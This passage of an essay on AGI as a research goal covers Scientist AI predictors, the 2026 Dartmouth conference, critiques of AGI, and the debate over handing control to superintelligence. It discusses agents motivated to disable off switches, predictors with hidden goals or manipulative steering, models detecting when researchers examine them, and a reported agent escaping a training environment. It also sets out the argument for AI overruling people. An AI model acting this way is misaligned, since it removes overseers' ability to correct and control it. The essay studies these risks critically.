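The writer Gwern Branwen answered Karnofsky's proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents would outcompete tools in the market because people slow a tool down. If a job takes 1,000 steps, an agent that needs one second per step finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends five minutes approving each step, the approvals alone take 83 hours. Branwen also argued that agents would become more intelligent because they can choose what to look at, try and calculate next.

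Bengio and his colleagues accept that companies may build powerful agents whatever the risks. They argue that much of the benefit of AI, especially in science, does not require agents, and that a trustworthy predictor could approve an agent's steps much faster than a person could. The first argument is reasonable for research in which experiments take weeks, because reading the AI's advice adds little delay, but it gives a company that wants AI to run its customer service little reason to avoid agents.

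The second reply gives up part of the original idea, because it would still involve agents. Bengio and his colleagues say that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with companies that have far more money. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its researchers are now working on "agentic extensions" of their own. Russell, by comparison, accepted from the start that the machine would act, and tried to make it uncertain about what people want.

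It would also take very little work to turn the predictor into an agent. A short program could do it by repeating these steps:

1. List some possible actions and ask the predictor how likely each one is to bring about the goal.
2. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
3. Add the result to the next question.

The program supplies the goal, the memory and the ability to act, and the predictor supplies the intelligence. The resulting agent would have a reason to disable its off switch, because it could not achieve its goal if it were turned off, even though the predictor itself has no goal of surviving. Bengio and his colleagues concede that someone could build such an agent, deliberately or by accident. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous answers, and they call for tight security and laws against misuse.

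These measures could work while LawZero controls the system, but a thief who stole the network could run it without the copy that does the checking. The design still has an advantage over an agent that acquires a hidden goal in training, because a person writes the goal into a program, where others can read and change it. That helps against accidents, but not against someone who deliberately gives the system a dangerous goal.

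### Answers that change what happens

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose a predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 5 per cent, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 5 per cent. If the forecast is 90 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, so choosing which one to publish requires some criterion besides accuracy.

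In 2025 Bengio and his colleagues suggested asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The forecast then doesn't depend on its own effects, but a regulator who wants to publish it needs to know what will happen afterwards. In the 2026 version, the predictor estimates the consequences of each possible announcement, and separate software chooses between them using rules that people wrote and can audit. A rule might be to prefer the announcement that makes a bank failure least likely, which is a goal, but one that people chose and can see.

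*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests a refinement for when the estimate of harm is uncertain. The software would estimate a range of probabilities and use the highest to decide whether to release the answer, withhold it or defer the decision. If the range were 0.5 to 7 per cent, a limit of 1 per cent would prevent immediate release, even though the lowest estimate is below the limit.

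A predictor might also learn to influence people if its developers rewarded it for what happened after it answered. For example, a predictor rewarded for long-term accuracy would do better in a more predictable world, so it might steer people towards making the world more predictable. The 2026 paper therefore forbids developers to reward or select predictors for the effects of their answers. Developers may record those effects as data for a later training run, but they may not choose one version of the predictor over another because its answers led to better results.

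Developers may find this rule hard to follow once they have customers. If hospitals cancel their subscriptions because the forecasts are too gloomy, and the company responds by releasing whichever version loses fewer customers, it is selecting for answers that please people. This selection would not appear in the training code, so auditors would have to examine the company's decisions as well as its software.

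### How to look for hidden goals

The 2026 safety case argues that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit even with the check in place. Its main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The possible predictors fall into groups according to how well they fit the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000.

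Bengio and his colleagues think R is tiny because serious harm would need many errors that all serve the same end. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the checker wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If each error independently had a 1 in 100 chance of occurring, the chance that all 10,000 would occur is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the errors, like those of Anthropic's safety checks, could have a common cause. A predictor that misjudges one kind of flattery as harmless might approve all 10,000 messages. The share of predictors with that fault might be 1 in 1,000, and nobody knows how to calculate that share for a real network.

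The theorem suggests experiments in which researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group those that fit the data equally well, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but a search that found none might have missed them. Tests of this kind cannot certify a predictor, as acknowledged in the safety case.

Researchers could also look for preferences directly in small artificial worlds. In one example from the paper, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. Left and right are otherwise alike, so a predictor without preferences that leans towards "right" at position −3 must lean equally towards "left" at position 3. A predictor steering the marker to position 5 breaks this rule because it has to favour "right" at both positions. One steering towards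 0 would pass, so researchers would need several such tests. The method is also harder to apply to real questions, which rarely have this symmetry.

To learn whether the system still has no goals as it grows stronger, researchers would have to repeat these tests on increasingly large predictors. They could not rely on average accuracy alone, because if a predictor gave 10 billion answers and 10,000 were wrong in a way that served a hidden goal, its accuracy would fall by only one part in a million. The warning sign would be that larger predictors made fewer errors overall, but their remaining errors about harm increasingly favoured the same outcome.

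The predictor's written explanations would help, because a theory that involves a hidden schemer should appear in them. But according to the safety case, a network may hold beliefs that it can't put into words. Researchers can alter its internal activity to look for such beliefs, but a model that detects these changes might be able to tell when people are training or examining it. In an experiment listed by LawZero, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify which sentence the researchers had disturbed inside the network, often with perfect accuracy.

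Researchers could measure how reliable these methods are by secretly training some predictors to have goals and asking a separate team to identify which ones. If the team caught 19 out of 20 among small predictors but only 10 out of 20 among large ones, finding no goals in a large predictor would be weak evidence that it had none.

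## Dartmouth in 2026 and the case against building thinking machines

Bengio's Scientist AI would answer questions and leave people to choose goals and act on them. Dartmouth College held a conference on what else people should keep for themselves from 29 to 31 October 2026, seventy years after the summer workshop. Its title was "What Must Remain Human?", and the Rockefeller Foundation again supplied some of the money. Dartmouth's *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference* lists the organisers' questions, which were in essence:

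- When does AI help people to judge well, and when does it let them down?
- Which judgements should people never leave to a machine?
- Who has to answer for its failures?
- What do people lose by using it?

In Dartmouth's announcement (2026), the college's president, Sian Leah Beilock, recalled the question of 1956 as "whether machines could simulate intelligence at all". In their bolder 1955 proposal, McCarthy and his colleagues took as a working assumption that machines could, and asked how. They could test an answer by writing a program. Researchers can also test part of the first question of 2026, for example by comparing doctors' diagnoses with and without AI. But no experiment can show where AI should never replace human judgement, because someone may want a human judge in court even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. Richard Gregory made this point in his paper for the 1972 meeting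 at Villa Serbelloni.

The organisers did not reject the founding goals. Peter DeSantis, whose work at Amazon includes AGI, gave one of the keynotes. For its anniversary award, the college chose Yann LeCun, who has long wanted to build machines that learn how the world works the way animals and children do.

### Murati and the other speakers

Mira Murati was the first main speaker. Dartmouth's *Conference Schedule* lists her conversation with Beilock as "The Future of Building is Human". Murati studied engineering at Dartmouth, was chief technology officer of OpenAI and now runs Thinking Machines Lab. Her company's name contains the founders' phrase, but she wants AI to extend human judgement. At its launch in February 2025, the company promised systems that work with people, "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems". That promise still allows it to build autonomous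 systems. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt existing models, which they could use to help their staff or to replace them.

Dartmouth's *Short Takes From the AI at 70 Conference* (2026) describes a session on war in which Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, cited an American defence directive that requires appropriate human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons. She said that in the American way of war, "there is a commander who is accountable". This establishes who is to blame, but a commander can be accountable for a weapon whose choices nobody had time to check. James Patton Rogers of King's College London noted that the United Nations had discussed such weapons for a decade with limited progress.

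Baker also doubted that nuclear arms control was a good model for AI. Governments can control the scarce material and knowledge needed for a bomb, and she thought it was probably too late to do the same for AI. She is right about models that anyone can download, but her argument is weaker for the most advanced models, because training them still takes large clusters of specialised chips.

Dartmouth researchers also planned to present early findings from a study of how using AI affects students' learning, confidence and judgement. The 1955 proposal did not consider how thinking machines would affect the people who used them.

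### Helping people think

The idea of building computers to help people think is almost as old as AI. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, set it out in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He once spent hours putting the results of several experiments into comparable form, then needed only seconds to see what they showed. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but the record suggested a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while a computer did the routine work in between.

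Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last forever, because he thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. He therefore allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, and added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

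Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at SRI, set no such limit in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as parts of one system, so a new tool might achieve little until people changed their methods too. For example, a machine that makes it easy to rearrange text lets a writer put down rough ideas first and order them later. Engelbart also wanted his researchers to build tools for their own work, so that each improvement would help them make the next. In this kind of self-improvement, people would improve along with their machines. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, on-screen editing and links between documents.

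Researchers with these two aims would try to improve different measurements. Suppose a doctor alone diagnoses 80 out of 100 cases correctly, a program alone gets 90 right, and the doctor using the program gets 86. A researcher who wants a thinking machine will try to raise the 90. Engelbart would have tried to raise the 86, perhaps by training the doctor or changing how the program explains its diagnoses, even if the program became no more accurate. He would also have had reason to test the doctor again without the program a year later. If the doctor's score alone had fallen to 70, using the program would have weakened the doctor's own diagnostic skill even though it improved the doctor's results at work.

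The same figures show a weakness in the idea, since more patients would get the right diagnosis if the hospital left the doctor out. Anyone who wants to keep the doctor then needs a reason other than accuracy. The reason might be that someone must be accountable, or that the hospital needs people who can tell when the program has gone wrong. Licklider and Engelbart seldom had to answer this objection, because few programs of their time could outperform an expert.

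From 1962 Licklider ran an office at ARPA (later DARPA) that funded both aims, paying for Engelbart's work and for AI research under McCarthy and Minsky. A single language model can now serve both, since it can suggest improvements to a person's draft or write the whole thing.

### Whether AGI is a useful goal

Weizenbaum had argued in 1976 that people should not give computers certain tasks. Some recent critics object to AGI even as an aim for research. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, who include Eryk Salvaggio, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

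1. *Illusion of consensus.* People use the same word for different aims and think they agree.
2. *Supercharging bad science.* It is hard to test claims about a vague goal, so poor experiments escape criticism.
3. *Presuming value-neutrality.* Researchers treat the goal as purely technical, although deciding which abilities matter involves moral and political choices.
4. *Goal lottery.* A goal can win because of money or circumstance, whatever its merits.
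5. *Generality debt.* Developers put off deciding what a system is for, in the hope that a general one will do everything.
6. *Normalised exclusion.* People and academic disciplines with other goals have little say.

They want researchers to choose specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more kinds of people in choosing.

Someone who wants AGI could answer the first two points by defining it better. Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. have both tried to do this, and both definitions can guide experiments. But they set different standards, so the critics are right that there is no consensus.

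A stronger reply, about generality debt, is that researchers spent decades on separate programs for translating, answering questions and summarising, and a single language model now does all three. McCarthy complained in 1998 that specific goals drew researchers away from human-level AI. The critics can fairly answer that language models grew partly out of work on a specific problem, predicting the next word, and that a hospital still has to decide what it wants a general model to do.

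### Where the goal came from

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the race to build AGI to seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the word in the title: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many of their members hope that technology will transform humanity and create a vast, flourishing civilisation. Gebru and Torres argue that this hope descends from twentieth-century eugenics, which also set out to improve the human species and ranked people by intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was once president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres think that the promise of utopia helps companies excuse the harm they do now, for example to poorly paid workers who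 label data.

This history explains part of the modern movement well. Yudkowsky was a singularitarian when he founded the institute that became MIRI, and Goertzel, who edited the first book on AGI, has written a manifesto for cosmism. It does not explain the founding goals, because Turing and the Dartmouth group stated theirs before most of these movements existed. MIRI also fits the argument poorly, because despite these roots it now wants to stop companies from building superintelligence. Someone who wants AGI to cure diseases can still reject eugenics and all seven movements. An idea's origins may justify examining it more closely, but they do not show that it is wrong.

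Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. An engineer tests a bridge for the loads it will carry, but an AGI has no particular use, so nobody can say what conditions to test it under. They would rather build systems with a defined purpose. A developer could reply that employers hire people who can do many jobs and test them only for the job they will do. That reply is good for a hospital that controls how its staff use a model, but weak for a chatbot that millions of strangers can ask anything. Researchers who worry about extinction have the same difficulty showing that a model is safe, but they seldom work with AI ethics researchers.

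### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that both hopes and fears about superintelligence lead people to misunderstand AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity, which changed almost everything, but slowly. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products. Factory owners took some 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI. They also expect people to stay in control of AI and to spend more and more of their working time supervising it.

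The events of 2026 support some of this. At Google DeepMind, people were still involved in most code changes. That fits the forecast about supervision, although the evidence comes from one company whose staff are unusually good at using AI.

Other results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's theory less well. They expected few real intellectual tasks to be like chess, where machines have far surpassed people, but the year's proofs suggest that parts of mathematics may become like chess too. Their theory allows for rapid change in mathematics, since proving a theorem doesn't require building a factory. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate is harder to reconcile with the theory, because faster invention could eventually shorten the later stages as well.

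Recent events count most against Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in human control. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Slow adoption does not protect against such an accident, because it can happen before any customer uses the model. They might point out that the company did manage to stop work. Most of their forecasts cover decades, so about twenty months of events cannot settle them.

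People who want AGI could accept the comparison with electricity and still want to build it, since starting early would bring the benefits of a slow technology sooner. They could also argue that AGI would adapt to us. Factories had to change their layouts to suit electric motors, but a machine with general abilities could learn an office's existing software and habits, as a new employee does. This is plausible for office work but less so for medicine, where patients and regulators will want to see years of results.

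### The case for handing over control

These critics doubt that AGI is a well-chosen goal. By autumn 2026, a more public argument had started about what people should do if companies reach superintelligence. In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said there was a "silent consensus" in the industry, which had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thought people agreed because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus.

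Supporters of a deliberate "handover" do think that it could be good. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that an AI makes better decisions than people do and wants what is best for them.
2. If people overrule it, they will usually get a worse result.
3. People who insist on control therefore choose deaths and poverty that the AI could have prevented.

In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes a version of this from the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was aligned. She also objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. Her second objection applies even if the AI makes no mistakes, because people who value a say in their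 own future lose something when they give it up, even if they become healthier and richer.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that a consensus had developed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. The report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), also cited Dario Amodei. In February he had said of decisions critical to life and safety that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values.

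Two of his rivals had already objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern, which he called "a terrible idea", and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called his view of such tasks "mixed". He thought automating them would often save lives, but that some uses might have to slow down or stop so that people could adapt to losing their jobs. He also wanted limits on AI that builds more powerful AI without enough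 supervision.

Altman, too, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

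The public record mostly supports Amodei's account of his own views. He had said earlier that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which directly contradicts the argument for handover. But his distinction is less clear than he suggests. Driving a car is a task, but deciding how to distribute a country's income is a form of government. His denial is also weak evidence of what his employees believe. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, bases his doubts partly on more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, though this is one observer's estimate, not a survey result.

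Handover could also happen without anyone choosing it. A company whose managers approve every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide in seconds. A government funded by taxes on AI companies rather than wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that, apart from not building superintelligence, the alternatives he has seen are either worse than handover or too unstable to last.

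### A limit relative to people

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to set the limit. The companies could raise the limit as safety methods improved and people became more able. The second condition resembles Engelbart's goal of augmenting human intellect. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than let it take control of the future from humanity.

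They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next at position *i*, then over *N* words

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. The score is convenient because developers already calculate it, but it is a strange way to compare models with people. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* that even quite small models already outperformed people at this task, long before anyone feared losing control of them. Perplexity may also miss abilities that a model gains later, through reinforcement learning. Altman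 and Brockman would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the real concern. Constantin notes that they did not say where the limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### Different reasons to oppose the same goal

MIRI's researchers oppose building superintelligence because they expect human extinction if researchers build it with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods" (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). Their objection has little to do with democracy or research policy. Better understanding could in principle remove it, but would not satisfy the other critics. The table compares what would happen to each objection if researchers solved alignment, or if AGI turned out to be many decades away.

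| Critics | Main objection | If researchers solved alignment | If AGI were many decades away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger and colleagues | A superintelligence would probably kill everyone | Largely answered | Less urgent |
| Teslo | People would lose control of their future without having agreed to it | Remains | Less urgent |
| Gebru and Torres | The pursuit of AGI already harms people and excuses the harm | Remains | Remains |
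| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | AGI is too vague to be a good research goal | Remains | Remains |

Some people hold several of these views at once. In *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that powerful AI would undermine society, and that people would either lose control to it or give it control.

Bensinger and Teslo could both support a ban on superintelligence, such as the one Sanders and Casar have proposed, but they would set different conditions for lifting it. For Bensinger and his colleagues, knowing how to make such a machine safe would be enough in principle. Teslo's argument implies that even proof of safety would not be enough, because people would also have to consent to living with the machine.
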